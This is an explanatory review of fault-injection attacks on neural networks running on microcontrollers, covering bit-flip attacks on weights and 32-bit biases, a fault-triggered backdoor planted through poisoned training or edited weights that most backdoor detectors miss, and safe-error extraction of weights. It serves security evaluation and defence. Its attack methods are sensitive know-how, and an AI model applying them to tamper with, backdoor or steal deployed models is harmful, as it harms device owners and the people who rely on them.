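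Hommes and colleagues also tried inserting idle instructions between the load and the write. After a pulse, the pixel had the value 191, which is the first half of the code for an idle instruction. They suspect, but haven't confirmed, that part of the program leaked into the data. The value was still predictable enough to use in an attack.

In the convolution code, the team targeted the double multiply-and-add instruction that CMSIS-NN relies on. A pulse at the right moment changed one byte of the layer's output to 127, the maximum for a signed 8-bit number, and left every other byte intact. The team then simulated skipping each nearby instruction. Skipping the targeted instruction also gave 127, while skipping either of its neighbours gave a different result. The fault was therefore probably a skipped instruction, even though it looks like a precise change to a single number in the output.

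The next table gives the share of all attempts that produced the intended fault. Crashes and attempts without any effect count as failures.

| Target | Electromagnetic pulse | Voltage glitch |
|---|---|---|
| Copying one input pixel | 34.3% | 32.2% |
| First convolution, handwritten digits | 20.2% | 99.9% |
| Second convolution, handwritten digits | 17.8% | 100% |
| One multiply-and-add instruction in the second convolution | 13.0% | No figure |
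| Second convolution, CIFAR-10 | 5.8% | 100% |

A low success rate matters less if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.13 and ten attempts, this is 75%, close to the 76% that Hommes and colleagues measured.

One success was enough to activate a backdoor they had planted in the model. On an ordinary model, the same one-byte change did not change accuracy.

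### Is this practical?

Huckelberry and colleagues' 2024 survey describes fault injection as expensive expert work that often destroys the chip. Hommes and colleagues, however, call electromagnetic and voltage methods inexpensive and report repeatable faults on intact chips.

Much of this disagreement goes away once lasers are considered separately. Breier and Hou concluded in 2022 that fault attacks are practical in many situations, often with equipment that costs less than $1,000, but that optical attacks are often impractical outside a laboratory because the chip must be prepared. Liu and colleagues' list of real hacks includes glitching attacks on a smart meter, a SpaceX Starlink terminal and the Nintendo Switch, while its only laser example is a set of cryptocurrency hardware wallets.

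The prices also cover different equipment. Gaine and colleagues put their electromagnetic bench at about €30,000 and their laser bench at about €100,000, but these are complete research set-ups that include the equipment to find weak spots on an unfamiliar chip. Breier and Hou found a commercial pulse generator for about $3,300, and several research groups have built their own for less. Lasers have also become cheaper. Tom's Hardware reported that two security researchers had built a laser tool for about $500 from a 3D-printed microscope design. They started the project because clients kept telling them that laser attacks were infeasible and too expensive.

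Published success rates are less useful for comparing methods. Liu and colleagues give 1.4% for clock and voltage glitches, about 2% for electromagnetic pulses and about 100% for lasers, but each figure comes from a single experiment. They also cite precisely timed clock glitches that worked every time, and Hommes and colleagues' voltage glitches succeeded 32% to 100% of the time, depending on the target.

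The best evidence about commercial chips comes from a contest. Raspberry Pi, the British computer maker, released the RP2350 microcontroller in August 2024 with defences against fault injection, and offered a prize for extracting a secret from its permanent memory. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* (January 2025) describes four winning entries and a fifth attack by Hextree, a security company that Raspberry Pi had hired to test the chip. Four of the five attacks used faults:

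- A voltage glitch made the chip skip an instruction while restarting, and it ran the attacker's code without checking the signature.
- Another voltage fault cut the power to the permanent memory during start-up. The memory kept returning the last value it had read, and the chip took this for its security settings.
- A laser pulse made the chip check the signature on one piece of software and then run another.
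- Two electromagnetic pulses stopped the chip from locking part of the permanent memory.

The remaining winner, the security company IOActive, imaged the memory with an ion beam and almost recovered the stored bits.

The RP2350 has circuits that detect glitches and reset the chip. *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the makers calibrated these detectors for the chip's full speed, although the restart code runs on a slower clock. According to IOActive, there are also only four detectors, so a local disturbance can miss them all. After the contest, Raspberry Pi lowered its estimates of how well the detectors work and how much a laser attack costs. It reports that a revision of the chip called A4 has since fixed three of the flaws.

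All of these attacks took expertise, and even Muench, who knew the field well, needed several months for the first one in the list. Muench and colleagues' *USENIX WOOT'25 Artifact Appendix* adds that the attack on the memory's power supply and the laser attack both required irreversible changes to the chip, which could have destroyed it. The other two fault attacks worked on unmodified chips. The survey's description therefore fits about half of these attacks.

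### Help that a real attacker would lack

The contest didn't involve a neural network. In the experiments that did, and in the preparatory ones, the researchers made the attack easier by using their control of the software on the chip.

| Experiment | Did the chip signal when to strike? | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Dumont and colleagues (2021) | The pulse was synchronised with the read | Short test code with idle instructions around the read, and no neural network |
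| Gaine and colleagues (2023) | Yes | Complete model, without Arm's optimised CMSIS-NN routines |
| Hommes and colleagues (2026) | Yes | Complete model with CMSIS-NN, compiled for speed, but with idle instructions added in some copying tests |
| Muench and colleagues (2025) | No, for the attack on the restart code | Raspberry Pi's own start-up code |

The unoptimised code is the smaller problem. The loop that Gaine and colleagues attacked fetches its counter from memory and stores it again on every pass, which looks like compiler output with optimisation turned off. A commercial product would probably use faster code with fewer places to attack. But the team also simulated a skipped instruction in a CMSIS-NN version, and the model gave the same answer for 98 of 100 pictures. Hommes and colleagues then produced real faults in optimised code.

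Their chips were easier targets than a finished product in other ways. For the electromagnetic tests, they ran the microcontroller at about a quarter of its top speed. For the voltage glitches that worked nearly every time, they used a board from a maker of fault injection tools and ran the chip even slower. Ordinary boards have capacitors that steady the supply voltage, so an attacker might have to remove some first.

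The missing signal is harder to replace. In both studies of complete models, the program switched on an output pin just before the target code ran, and the equipment used that signal to time its pulse. A product on sale wouldn't provide one. Gaine and colleagues suggest using the chip's electromagnetic emissions instead, since a neural network's loops produce a recognisable pattern, but they left this for later work. Muench did the attack without a signal from the chip, although it helped that the attack began with a command Muench sent to it. Someone who can choose when a device starts an inference would have a similar starting point.

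Poor timing mainly increases the number of attempts an attacker needs. Suppose a pulse succeeds 13% of the time at the right moment, but the attacker can only narrow that moment down to 100 equally likely candidates. The success rate falls to 0.13%, and it takes about 530 attempts to have an even chance of one success. This is no great obstacle for an attacker who wants to learn the weights on their own device, since an automated set-up can run the same input all night. It would usually rule out an attack on one particular decision by someone else's device, such as whether a door camera recognises the person in front of it.

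## How much harm do a few altered bits do?

An attacker who flips about a dozen well-chosen bits can reduce an 8-bit neural network's accuracy to the level of random guessing, while a hundred random flips may do almost no damage. Rakin, He and Fan showed both effects in *Bit-Flip Attack* (2019), using simulations of ResNet-18, an image classifier whose weights take up 93 million bits. Flipping 13 chosen bits lowered its accuracy from about 70% to 0.1%, the level of guessing among 1,000 categories, whereas flipping 100 random bits lowered it by less than one percentage point.

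### The attacker's problem

The attacker wants to raise the model's loss, a number that grows as the model's answers move away from the correct ones. Dumont and colleagues state the problem as

maximise over W′: Σ L(M(xᵢ; W′), yᵢ)

subject to: HD(W′, W) ≤ S

W is the original set of weights and W′ the altered one. M(xᵢ; W′) is the altered model's answer to a test input xᵢ, and yᵢ is the correct answer. L is the loss, which the attacker adds up over a small set of test inputs. HD, the Hamming distance, is the number of bits that differ between W and W′, and S is the most bits the attacker may change.

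The limit S reflects the effort of a physical attack, where each altered bit may take another laser pulse. It matters much less to an attacker who can reflash the device and so replace the whole model.

### Choosing the bits

Trying every combination of five bits isn't feasible. The CIFAR-10 classifier's weights contain 715,520 bits, so there are about 1.6 × 10²⁷ combinations.

Rakin and colleagues instead used the gradient, which gives the slope of the loss for each weight. A training program calculates the gradient to move each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The attacker calculates the same slopes but moves in the direction that raises it.

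A stored weight can only change by whole bits, so the attacker needs a slope for each bit. An 8-bit weight has the value

w = scale × (−128b₇ + 64b₆ + 32b₅ + … + b₀)

where each b is 0 or 1. The slope for a bit is therefore the slope for the weight, times the scale, times what the bit is worth.

Suppose a weight is stored as 5, or 00000101, with a scale of 1/256. Its slope is −2, so the loss rises when the weight falls. The table shows what the slopes predict for four of its bits.

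| Bit worth | Value now | Slope for the bit | Stored weight after a flip | Predicted change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −128 | 0 | +1 | −123 | +1 |
| 64 | 0 | −0.5 | 69 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | −0.03 | 1 | +0.03 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.02 | 7 | −0.02 |

Setting the sign bit does by far the most harm. Setting the bit worth 2 would slightly improve the model's answers, so the attacker leaves it unchanged. Within any one weight, the sign bit always has the steepest slope, but flipping it helps the attacker only if it doesn't already have the harmful value.

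The full search works as follows:

1. The attacker runs a small batch of inputs through a copy of the model and calculates the slope for every bit.
2. In each layer, the attacker picks the bit with the steepest slope, flips it, measures the new loss, and restores the bit.
3. The attacker compares the layers and permanently flips the bit that raised the loss most.
4. The attacker recalculates the slopes for the damaged model and repeats the search until the accuracy is low enough or the budget runs out.

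The second step is necessary because a slope predicts only the effect of small changes, and flipping a sign bit moves a weight by half its range. The search also considers one bit at a time, so it can miss a combination that would do more damage. A better attack might need fewer flips than this search does, so a manufacturer shouldn't treat the number it finds as a safety margin.

The attacker needs the model's weights but very little data. For CIFAR-10, Rakin and colleagues used 128 pictures and treated the intact model's answers as correct. In five trials on ResNet-20, a smaller relative of ResNet-18, 7 to 17 bit flips reduced the accuracy of an 8-bit version from 92% to below 11%. Guessing gives 10%. Storing the weights in 6 or 4 bits made no clear difference.

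The position of the damage can matter more. In another network, VGG16, accuracy fell to 10% after 20 flips in the first layer but stayed at 85% after 20 flips in the last. An error in an early layer passes through all the later ones and can grow as it does. In ResNet models, however, the team found that the most damaging bits were spread more evenly.

### A test on a real microcontroller

These were simulations in which every flip succeeded and lasted. In 2023, Dumont and colleagues carried out a version of the attack with a laser on a Cortex-M3 chip with 128 kB of flash. Their model recognised handwritten digits. They first compressed each picture to 50 numbers, which the model passed through a single hidden layer of ten neurons. The model had 620 parameters, or 4,960 bits, and was 92% accurate.

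The laser limited which bits the team could change. Each 32-bit word of flash held four weights, and from any one position, the beam reached the same bit of one weight in each word. The team could therefore alter at most a quarter of the weights from that position. They could also only change a 0 to a 1.

The researchers first fired the laser every time the chip read a weight, without choosing targets. The largest accuracy drop, 65.5%, came with 25 bit-sets. They then adapted the gradient search to the laser. For each beam position, a program ranked the bits by gradient, discarded those that were already 1 or out of reach, and chose up to 20. The best position set the sign bit of the second weight in each word.

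The team moved the laser there and fired only when the chip read one of the chosen weights. Five bit-sets, about 0.1% of the model's bits, lowered accuracy from 92% to 39%. Ten lowered it to 25%, and further bit-sets had no effect.

The simulation had predicted nearly the same curve, though the chip did slightly worse. The team attribute the difference to the width of the beam, which may also have disturbed neighbouring memory cells. The close match suggests that an evaluator can search for the worst bits in software and confirm the result with a few pulses. However, each accuracy figure comes from only 100 pictures, so sampling error could shift it by up to about ten points.

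The model was also tiny, with only ten hidden neurons, so an attacker who corrupts one of them corrupts a tenth of the last layer's inputs. The CIFAR-10 classifier has 144 times as many weights.

It had no convolutional layers either, which made the laser more effective. In a fully connected layer, the chip reads each weight once per picture, so one pulse corrupts everything that weight contributes. In a convolutional layer, the chip reads the same weight many times, and the attacker might need hundreds of pulses for the same effect. The stored weights stayed intact even in the small model, so the team had to repeat the pulses for every picture.

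Size alone may not protect a larger model. In Rakin and colleagues' simulations, ResNet-50 had more than twice as many bits as ResNet-18 but needed fewer flips, 11 rather than 13. Dumont and colleagues argue that the real obstacle is working out how a more complex chip arranges its flash. They may be right about fully connected layers, but results from 620 parameters can't show how well a laser would work against a convolutional network.

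### The weakness of 32-bit biases

Rakin and colleagues search only the quantized weights, and flipping one bit can't change such a weight by more than half its range. A bias in Google's format has 32 bits, and flipping some of them changes the bias by far more than any value the network normally uses.

A small positive bias has a 0 in bit 30, counting from 0 at the right. Changing that bit to 1 adds 2³⁰, about 1.07 billion, to the bias. The largest product of two signed 8-bit values is −128 × −128 = 16,384, so the altered bit adds as much as 65,536 such products. Each output of the CIFAR-10 classifier's second convolution sums only 800 products, so in a layer of that size no picture could offset the error. The chip would cut off the result at 127, so the filter would output 127 at every position in every picture.

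Flipping a less significant bit of a bias can also do harm. The layers in one of Hommes and colleagues' models divide their 32-bit totals by 512 to get back to 8 bits. Bit 16 of a bias is worth 65,536, so flipping it moves the output by 128 steps, half the 8-bit range. Flipping any higher bit moves the output at least as far, so half of the bias's 32 bits are dangerous. By comparison, flipping the sign bit of a weight in the same layer can move an output by at most 32 steps, and only if the matching input is as large as possible.

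In 2026, Abumandour and colleagues flipped one random bit at a time, either in the quantized weights or in the few high-precision values, which are mostly biases. In ResNet18, a flip in a high-precision value lowered accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, while the median loss for a flip in a quantized weight was 0.

A bit flip in a high-precision value changed a median of 54% of the intermediate results by more than 10%, compared with a median of 1% for a flip in a weight.

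The weights held between 90.3% and 99.8% of the bits in the six smaller networks, which explains why random flips across a whole model usually seem harmless. Although the median is 0, a few weight flips are very damaging. The gradient search is meant to find them, but an attacker who targets the biases doesn't need it.

Three of the six networks are small enough for microcontrollers. The table shows what happened when the team attacked them on a real computer.

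| | DS-CNN | ResNet8 | MobileNetV1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Recognising spoken commands | Sorting CIFAR-10 pictures | Detecting a person in a picture |
| Parameters | 22,600 | 77,700 | 211,000 |
| Accuracy before the attack | 92.0% | 78.0% | 85.4% |
| Median accuracy after the attack | 9.0% | 11.1% | 50.2% |
| Accuracy of guessing | 9.6% | 11.2% | 50.0% |
| Average flips in the targeted values | 2.4 | 3.0 | 5.3 |

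The attack therefore left all three models with no useful accuracy. In a separate simulation where every flip worked, successful runs against DS-CNN, ResNet8 and two larger networks needed a median of 2 to 4 flips. The gradient search needed 6 to 19 on the same four networks, even though it had access to the weights.

The computer in the table was an Intel server. The team flipped the bits in its DRAM with Rowhammer, which doesn't work on a microcontroller's internal flash. They exclude on-chip SRAM from the scope of their attack and leave other kinds of fault to future work.

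The sensitivity of the biases comes from the model's arithmetic, so it should be the same on any device that stores 32-bit biases, provided the change to the bias lasts. Someone with write access to the flash could make a lasting change, but could also do as much damage in many other ways. A fault during a single read would do less damage in a convolutional layer, because it would spoil only one or a few of the outputs that use the bias.

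The choice of deployment tool also matters. NNoM uses 8-bit biases, so one flip can't push a bias far beyond the range the converter allows for. Using fewer bits for the weights doesn't help if the biases stay at 32 bits. When Abumandour and colleagues tried this on ResNet8 with 4-bit weights, the attack still reduced the model to guessing in 98.7% of runs.

### Are integers safer than floating point?

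Quantization does protect the weights themselves, as earlier work on floating-point models shows. *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019) found that bit flips that damage such models do so by drastically increasing a parameter's value. Common training techniques such as dropout and batch normalisation barely reduced the number of vulnerable parameters.

The reason lies in how floating-point numbers work. A 32-bit number has a sign, an exponent e and a fraction m, and its value is

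±2^(e − 127) × 1.m

A weight of 0.3 is 1.2 × 2⁻², so e is 125. Flipping the top bit of the exponent adds 128 to e, and the weight becomes 1.2 × 2¹²⁶, or about 10³⁸. In the 8-bit format from the earlier example, the worst flip changes the same weight to −0.2.

Breier and colleagues tested the difference with electromagnetic pulses in February 2026. They stored each of four image classifiers in four formats: 32-bit and 16-bit floating point, and 8-bit and 4-bit integers. They loaded the weights into a memory chip in segments of up to 4 MB, applied a single pulse, read the data back, and measured the damaged model's accuracy on 4,096 pictures.

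The pulse changed about 6 to 7.5% of the bits in every format, so any difference in accuracy came mainly from how the changed bits affected each format. The table shows accuracy after a pulse hit the front, middle or back part of a model. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.1%.

| Model and format | Intact | Front | Middle | Back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, 32-bit floating point | 68.3% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.12% |
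| VGG-11, 8-bit integers | 68.2% | 0.15% | 68.1% | 54.1% |
| ResNet-50, 8-bit integers | 75.2% | 0.15% | 5.2% | 49.1% |
| ResNet-18, 8-bit integers | 68.8% | 0.07% | 0.68% | 6.4% |

Every 32-bit floating-point model collapsed, wherever the pulse hit. Some weights grew to around 10³⁸, and about 1.3% became "not a number", a code for undefined results that spreads through any calculation it enters. The integer models couldn't fail this way. Breier and colleagues recommend 8-bit integers as the best balance of accuracy and resistance to faults.

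That advice is sound for choosing between formats, but the numbers for VGG-11 don't apply to microcontrollers. One of its layers takes up 98 MB at 8 bits, so a pulse on a 4 MB segment altered only about 0.6% of that layer's weights. The microcontroller boards compared earlier have 1 or 2 MB of flash, so a 4 MB segment would hold an entire model for any of them, including the first layers, where damage ruined every integer model in the table.

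The pulse was also far less selective than a bit-flip attack. Changing 7.5% of a full 4 MB segment alters about 2.5 million bits, whereas flipping 13 bits ruined ResNet-18 in Rakin and colleagues' simulations.

The experiment was also limited because the weights were in a separate SRAM chip and a graphics card ran the damaged models. It therefore measured how models respond to corrupted weights, not how easily someone could corrupt them inside a working microcontroller. But the team cite a 2025 experiment by Goswami and colleagues on hardware for small 8-bit models, in which pulses during weight loading reduced accuracy by up to 40%. Larger models, which have more redundancy, lost less accuracy.

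Breier and colleagues found that integers are sturdier, yet 32-bit biases are extremely sensitive even though they are integers too. The difference depends on how far the largest value a format can hold exceeds the values the network normally stores in it. The converter scales the 8-bit weights to fill most of their range, so an error cannot go far beyond the normal values. A 32-bit bias or a floating-point weight usually occupies only a small part of its range, so a single flip can create a value thousands or billions of times too large.

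Breier and colleagues damaged weights, and Abumandour and colleagues examined what else an "8-bit model" contains. Using 8-bit weights gives real protection against random errors in those weights, but an attacker can bypass it by targeting the biases.

### Making a model give a chosen answer

A model whose accuracy suddenly drops to chance will probably attract attention, so an attacker may prefer one that works normally except in a particular case, for example a door camera that accepts one unauthorised face.

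Bai, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits*, adapted the attacker's problem to this goal:

minimise over b′: λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂

subject to: HD(b′, b) ≤ k

The original and altered bits are b and b′, and k is the maximum number of bits the attacker may change. L₁ is small when the model gives the attacker's chosen answer for the chosen picture, and L₂ is small when the model still gives correct answers for other pictures. The two λ values set how much weight the attacker gives to each of these goals.

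In simulations on an 8-bit ResNet-18, the team needed an average of 7.37 bit flips to make the model misclassify one chosen picture as intended. The attack always worked, and accuracy on other pictures fell by only 0.09%. In a second version, the attacker also adds a pattern to the input. An average of 3.4 flips made the model give the attacker's chosen answer for 95.6% of the pictures with the pattern.

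This attack needs no earlier tampering, but Bai and colleagues assume the attacker knows the whole model and can flip any bit in either direction. The bit-set laser can flip bits in only one direction. On a microcontroller, the attack would suit someone who can rewrite the flash and wants to leave the model's behaviour almost unchanged.

In July 2026, Hommes and colleagues instead used a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. The trigger is usually something in the input, such as an unusual pixel. In their attack, it is a physical fault that occurs while the model is running, and the attacker does not need to alter the picture.

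The attacker must plant the backdoor before using it. Hommes and colleagues did this in two ways:

- **Poisoned training.** For 10% of the training samples, they overwrote a single value inside the network with the value that the fault would later produce, and changed the label to 7. The network learned to answer 7 whenever that value appeared.
- **Edited weights.** They changed weights in three layers of a finished digit classifier, creating a path from the trigger value to the output for 7. This required no training data.

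Without the fault, the poisoned digit classifiers were more than 99% accurate, and the edited one was 97.4% accurate. The fault came from a single pulse that changed one byte in the output of an early layer to 127, as described in the previous section. The rest of the network ran normally.

The backdoor worked in every test where the fault produced the intended value on the chip. The whole attack therefore succeeds as often as the fault does, from 5.8% of attempts with electromagnetic pulses on the CIFAR-10 model to 100% with some voltage glitches. When the team targeted a single multiply-and-add instruction, the median number of attempts before the first success was six.

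The researchers then checked whether four well-known backdoor detectors could find the hidden behaviour. Neural Cleanse looks for a small change to the input that makes the network put every picture in the same category. STRIP overlays other pictures on the input and checks whether the answer stays suspiciously constant. Activation Clustering looks for samples that form a separate group inside the network. ABS stimulates individual neurons to see whether any controls the answer.

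| Location of the trigger | Detectors that found it, handwritten digits | Detectors that found it, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| One pixel of the input | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Output of the first convolution | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Output of the second convolution | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

The detectors did worse as the trigger moved deeper into the network, largely because most of them look for triggers in the input. The team also adapted STRIP by injecting the fault during its checks. This version caught the backdoor almost every time but also rejected nearly all the harmless inputs.

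These results apply only to a model that the attacker has already tampered with. On an ordinary model, the same one-byte fault left accuracy unchanged, so someone who buys a device and points a coil at it can't choose the model's output this way. The attacker needs access to the training data or the finished model, and later has to bring fault equipment to the device at the right moment.

Someone with the first kind of access could instead plant a conventional backdoor and trigger it without any equipment, by showing the device a marked picture. The fault-triggered version is worth the trouble only if the attacker expects the buyer to test for backdoors or can't control what the device sees. A manufacturer that compares the installed weights with a trusted copy would notice edits, but not a backdoor planted through poisoned training data, because the trusted copy would contain it too.

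## How does altering memory reveal the weights?

An attacker can use bit-set faults to read stored bits, because forcing a bit to 1 can change the output only if the bit was 0. Cryptographers call this a safe-error attack. In 2023, Hector and colleagues used it, mostly in simulation, to recover most of the important bits of two small neural networks. They then trained copies whose predictions nearly matched those of the originals.

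### From secret keys to weights

Hector and colleagues trace the attack to a paper that Yen and Joye published in 2000. It targeted a device that encrypts messages with a secret key. The attacker has the device encrypt the same message twice, forcing the first bit of the key to 1 the second time. If the results differ, the bit was 0. If they match, the bit was already 1 and the fault was harmless, or "safe". The attacker repeats this for every bit of the key.

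Yen and Joye's "Checking before output may not be enough against fault-based cryptanalysis" shows that a device that withholds wrong results can still leak the key. When the device withholds a result, the attacker can infer that the fault changed it, and therefore that the key bit was 0.

In a neural network, the weights take the place of the key, and the attacker compares the scores the model gives to each category. The weights can leak even if the scores change only slightly and the final answer stays the same.

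| Stored bit | Bit the processor receives | Model's scores | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Change | The bit is 0 |
| 0 | 1 | Stay the same | Nothing certain |
| 1 | 1 | Stay the same | Nothing certain |

With a key, an unchanged result almost always means that the bit is 1, since changing one bit of a key scrambles the whole output. With a neural network, the attacker can't be sure, because the output can stay the same even when a weight has changed. The input multiplied by that weight may be zero, the layer may replace the result with zero either way, or the difference may disappear in rounding.

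Many simulations round only the weights and do the rest of the arithmetic in floating point. Hector and colleagues found that the attack easily recovers most of the bits in that case. Real microcontroller software also rounds the activations and the final scores, which NNoM gives as whole numbers from 0 to 127. The team simulated this full rounding, which gave their attack much less information to work with.

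### Inferring the bits that never react

The fault never changes a bit that is already 1, but the attacker can often work out that bit's value from the other bits of the same weight. Hector and colleagues give the example of a weight of 125, stored as 01111101.

| Bit worth | Stored bit | Do the scores change? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| −128 | 0 | Yes | 0, observed |
| 64 | 1 | No | 1, inferred |
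| 32 | 1 | No | 1, inferred |
| 16 | 1 | No | 1, inferred |
| 8 | 1 | No | 1, inferred |
| 4 | 1 | No | 1, inferred |
| 2 | 0 | Yes | 0, observed |
| 1 | 1 | No | Unknown |

Adding 2 to the weight was enough to change the scores. If the bit worth 4 had been 0, forcing it to 1 would have added 4, which should have changed the scores as well. It had no effect, so the bit is probably 1, and the same reasoning applies to the bits worth 8, 16, 32 and 64. The last bit stays unknown because a change of 1 may be too small to notice. The attacker now knows seven of the eight bits and that the weight is either 124 or 125. (The paper's text gives the total as six bits, but its own example yields seven.)

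This rule raised the share of recovered bits in the CIFAR-10 classifier from 47% to 80%, using 5,000 specially made inputs. The 47% was probably close to the limit of direct observation. If a network's weights are spread evenly around zero, about half of their bits are 1, and the attacker can never observe those directly.

The sign bit of a negative weight is always 1, and the rule is also the only way to recover it. A weight of −2, for example, is 11111110. If the attacker observes the 0 at the end, the rule gives the other seven bits. A weight of −1 has no zeros, so the attack reveals nothing about it.

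The inference can be wrong because later layers may cancel out a larger change but not a smaller one. Such errors are rare if the attacker tries enough inputs. Fewer than 1% of the inferred bits were wrong with 150 inputs for the CIFAR-10 classifier and 300 for the team's other model.

### Why uncertain answers reveal more

That other model recognises handwritten digits. It has three fully connected layers with 128, 64 and 10 neurons, no biases, and 109,184 weights.

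Hector and colleagues noticed that some inputs revealed thousands of bits and others none. The difference depended mainly on how certain the model was. They called an input "certain" if the model gave one category the full score of 127 and every other category 0, and "uncertain" if it gave at least two categories a score above 0.

| | Digit model | CIFAR-10 classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Average bits revealed by a certain input | 131 | 1,656 |
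| Average bits revealed by an uncertain input | 8,438 | 55,388 |
| Certain inputs that revealed nothing | 48% | 14% |
| Uncertain inputs that revealed nothing | 0% | 0% |

An uncertain input therefore revealed 64 times as many bits in the digit model and 33 times as many in the classifier. A simplified case with two categories shows why. Classifiers usually end with a softmax function, which turns one category's lead d over the other into a score:

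score = 127 / (1 + e^(−d))

The chip rounds this to a whole number. With a lead of 10, the score is 127, and a fault would have to cut the lead to about 5.5 before the score dropped to 126. With no lead, a change of about 0.03 moves the score by one. A small disturbance inside the network is therefore much more likely to change the score when the model is undecided.

For this, the attacker only needs inputs that produce uncertain scores, and they don't have to be realistic pictures. Random noise worked well on the digit model, where 90% of 5,000 noise images gave uncertain scores. It was nearly useless on the CIFAR-10 classifier, which gave confident scores for more than 99% of the noise images and almost always put them in the same category.

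For the classifier, the team therefore made inputs with a genetic algorithm, a search method loosely based on evolution. It starts with noise images and a target, such as scores split between several categories. It keeps the images whose scores come closest to the target, alters or combines them, and repeats. The attacker has to see the model's scores but doesn't need its weights or training data.

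The attack recovered 80% of the classifier's most significant bits with 150 of these inputs, and 90% with 1,500. More inputs added little. The team also recovered over 80% of the six most significant bits of each weight.

All these results depend on the attacker seeing the scores. A product that only unlocks a door or switches on a lamp shows at most the final category. An attacker could still look for inputs so close to a tie that a fault changes the category, but each input would probably reveal far fewer bits. Hector and colleagues did not test this case.

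### Training a copy from partial bits

The recovered bits alone don't make a working model. When Hector and colleagues filled in the missing bits at random, the copy of the CIFAR-10 classifier was only 26% accurate, even with at least 90% of the most significant bits recovered. The copy of the digit model reached 76%.

They then trained the copies on 8% of the original training data, about 4,000 pictures for the classifier. They followed the training method in *DeepSteal* by Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues (2021), who had used Rowhammer to steal weights from a computer's DRAM.

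The method turns the known bits of each weight into a range. If the first two bits are 0, for instance, the weight must lie between 0 and 63. The training program starts from the middle of the range and minimises

L = L(answers) + λ × Σ ‖W − W(mean)‖

The first term is the ordinary loss, which is small when the copy classifies the training pictures correctly. The second term grows as the weights W move away from the middle of their ranges, W(mean), and λ sets how much this term counts. If a weight leaves its range, the program moves it back to the nearest limit. It keeps fully recovered weights fixed and trains weights with no known bits in the usual way.

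The known bits help because 4,000 pictures are far too few to determine 89,440 weights. Many different sets of weights would fit those pictures, and the ranges keep training close to the original set.

Hector and colleagues judged each copy in three ways. Accuracy is the share of test pictures the copy classifies correctly. Fidelity is the share on which it gives the same answer as the original, including when the original is wrong. They also used the copy to make adversarial inputs, pictures with small changes designed to cause a wrong answer, and tested these on the original. The last column shows the original's accuracy on those pictures, so a low number means a successful attack.

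| CIFAR-10 classifier | Accuracy | Fidelity | Original's accuracy on adversarial inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy with 90% of top bits | 75.3% | 85.6% | 1.8% |
| Copy with 80% of top bits | 69.4% | 77.0% | 5.6% |
| Copy with 70% of top bits | 54.6% | 61.1% | 13.0% |
| Copy with 60% of top bits | 40.6% | 44.7% | 34.8% |
| Original | 79.4% | 100% | 0.4% |

The best copy was about four percentage points less accurate than the original. Adversarial inputs made using this copy worked almost as well as those made using the original's weights. The best copy of the digit model was 92.9% accurate, compared with 94.9% for the original, and had a fidelity of 96.4%.

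The table lacks an important comparison. Hector and colleagues don't report how good a model an attacker could train without stealing any bits, using the known architecture and 8% of the training data. Rakin and colleagues reported this for ResNet-18 on the same kind of pictures.

| ResNet-18 | Accuracy | Fidelity | Original's accuracy on adversarial inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without stolen bits | 72.7% | 73.6% | 62.6% |
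| Trained with about 90% of top bits | 88.7% | 90.6% | 2.2% |
| Original | 93.2% | 100% | 0.0% |

The stolen bits added 16 percentage points of accuracy and 17 of fidelity. They improved the adversarial inputs most. The original model still classified most of these pictures correctly when the attacker made them using a copy trained without stolen bits.

The comparison is probably similar for the CIFAR-10 classifier, but a copy with only 60% of the top bits may well be worse than one trained without any. Rakin and colleagues warn that tight limits on the weights can hurt training when the attacker has recovered only a few bits. The baseline matters even more for the digit model, because handwritten digits are easy to learn and 8% of the data might be enough to train a model about as accurate as the best copy. The 92.9% accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the stolen bits helped.

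### What the team did on a chip

The results for both models came from a simulation that reproduces NNoM's output on a Cortex-M processor. Hector and colleagues also tried the attack with a laser on a real Cortex-M3 chip, using the 620-parameter digit recogniser from Dumont and colleagues' experiment.

With only 15 specially made inputs, the attack recovered 90% of the most significant bits. The laser set the targeted bits with perfect repeatability. The reported results cover how many bits were recovered on the chip but not how well a copy trained from those bits performed.

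The team had help that a thief would lack. They knew the weights in advance, the chip signalled when it was loading the target weight, and they compiled the program without optimisation. They describe the work as a first practical experiment and suggest replacing the signal with side-channel measurements. This seems feasible on a simple chip, because Breier, Jap and colleagues (2020), in *SNIFF*, recorded the electromagnetic emissions of a Cortex-M3 running a small network and could distinguish each layer and each multiplication.

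The attack takes one inference and one fault for every combination of a bit and an input, so the total time is

time = inputs × bits × time per inference

Excluding biases, the small network has 600 weights, or 4,800 bits. Each inference took 0.15 seconds, so an attack with 15 inputs takes 15 × 4,800 × 0.15 = 10,800 seconds, the three hours that Hector and colleagues report. Attacking only the most significant bits would take about 20 minutes.

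The same formula roughly estimates how long the CIFAR-10 classifier would take. The times below are extrapolations, not results from the paper, and assume the same 0.15 seconds per inference.

| Bits attacked per weight | Inputs | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 23 days |
| 1 | 1,500 | 233 days |
| 8 | 150 | 186 days |
| 8 | 1,500 | 5.1 years |

Even the shortest attack would require 13.4 million laser pulses, compared with 72,000 in the chip experiment. An attacker could save some time by skipping bits that have already reacted. They could also divide the work among several devices, since every unit holds the same weights, but each device would need its own laser.

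The time per inference depends heavily on the chip. Lai and colleagues' Cortex-M7 processed a picture in about 0.1 seconds, which would cut the 23 days to about 15. The Cortex-M3 in the laser experiment ran at 8 MHz, and the classifier needs about 12.3 million multiplications per picture. Even at one multiplication per clock cycle, such a chip would take at least 1.5 seconds per picture, and the 23 days would become about eight months.

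An attacker who targets only the top bits also can't use the rule for inferring ones, because it relies on observing less significant bits. The attacker would have to assume that every sign bit that never reacts is 1. With enough inputs this is usually right, but the attacker would mistake some positive weights for negative ones.

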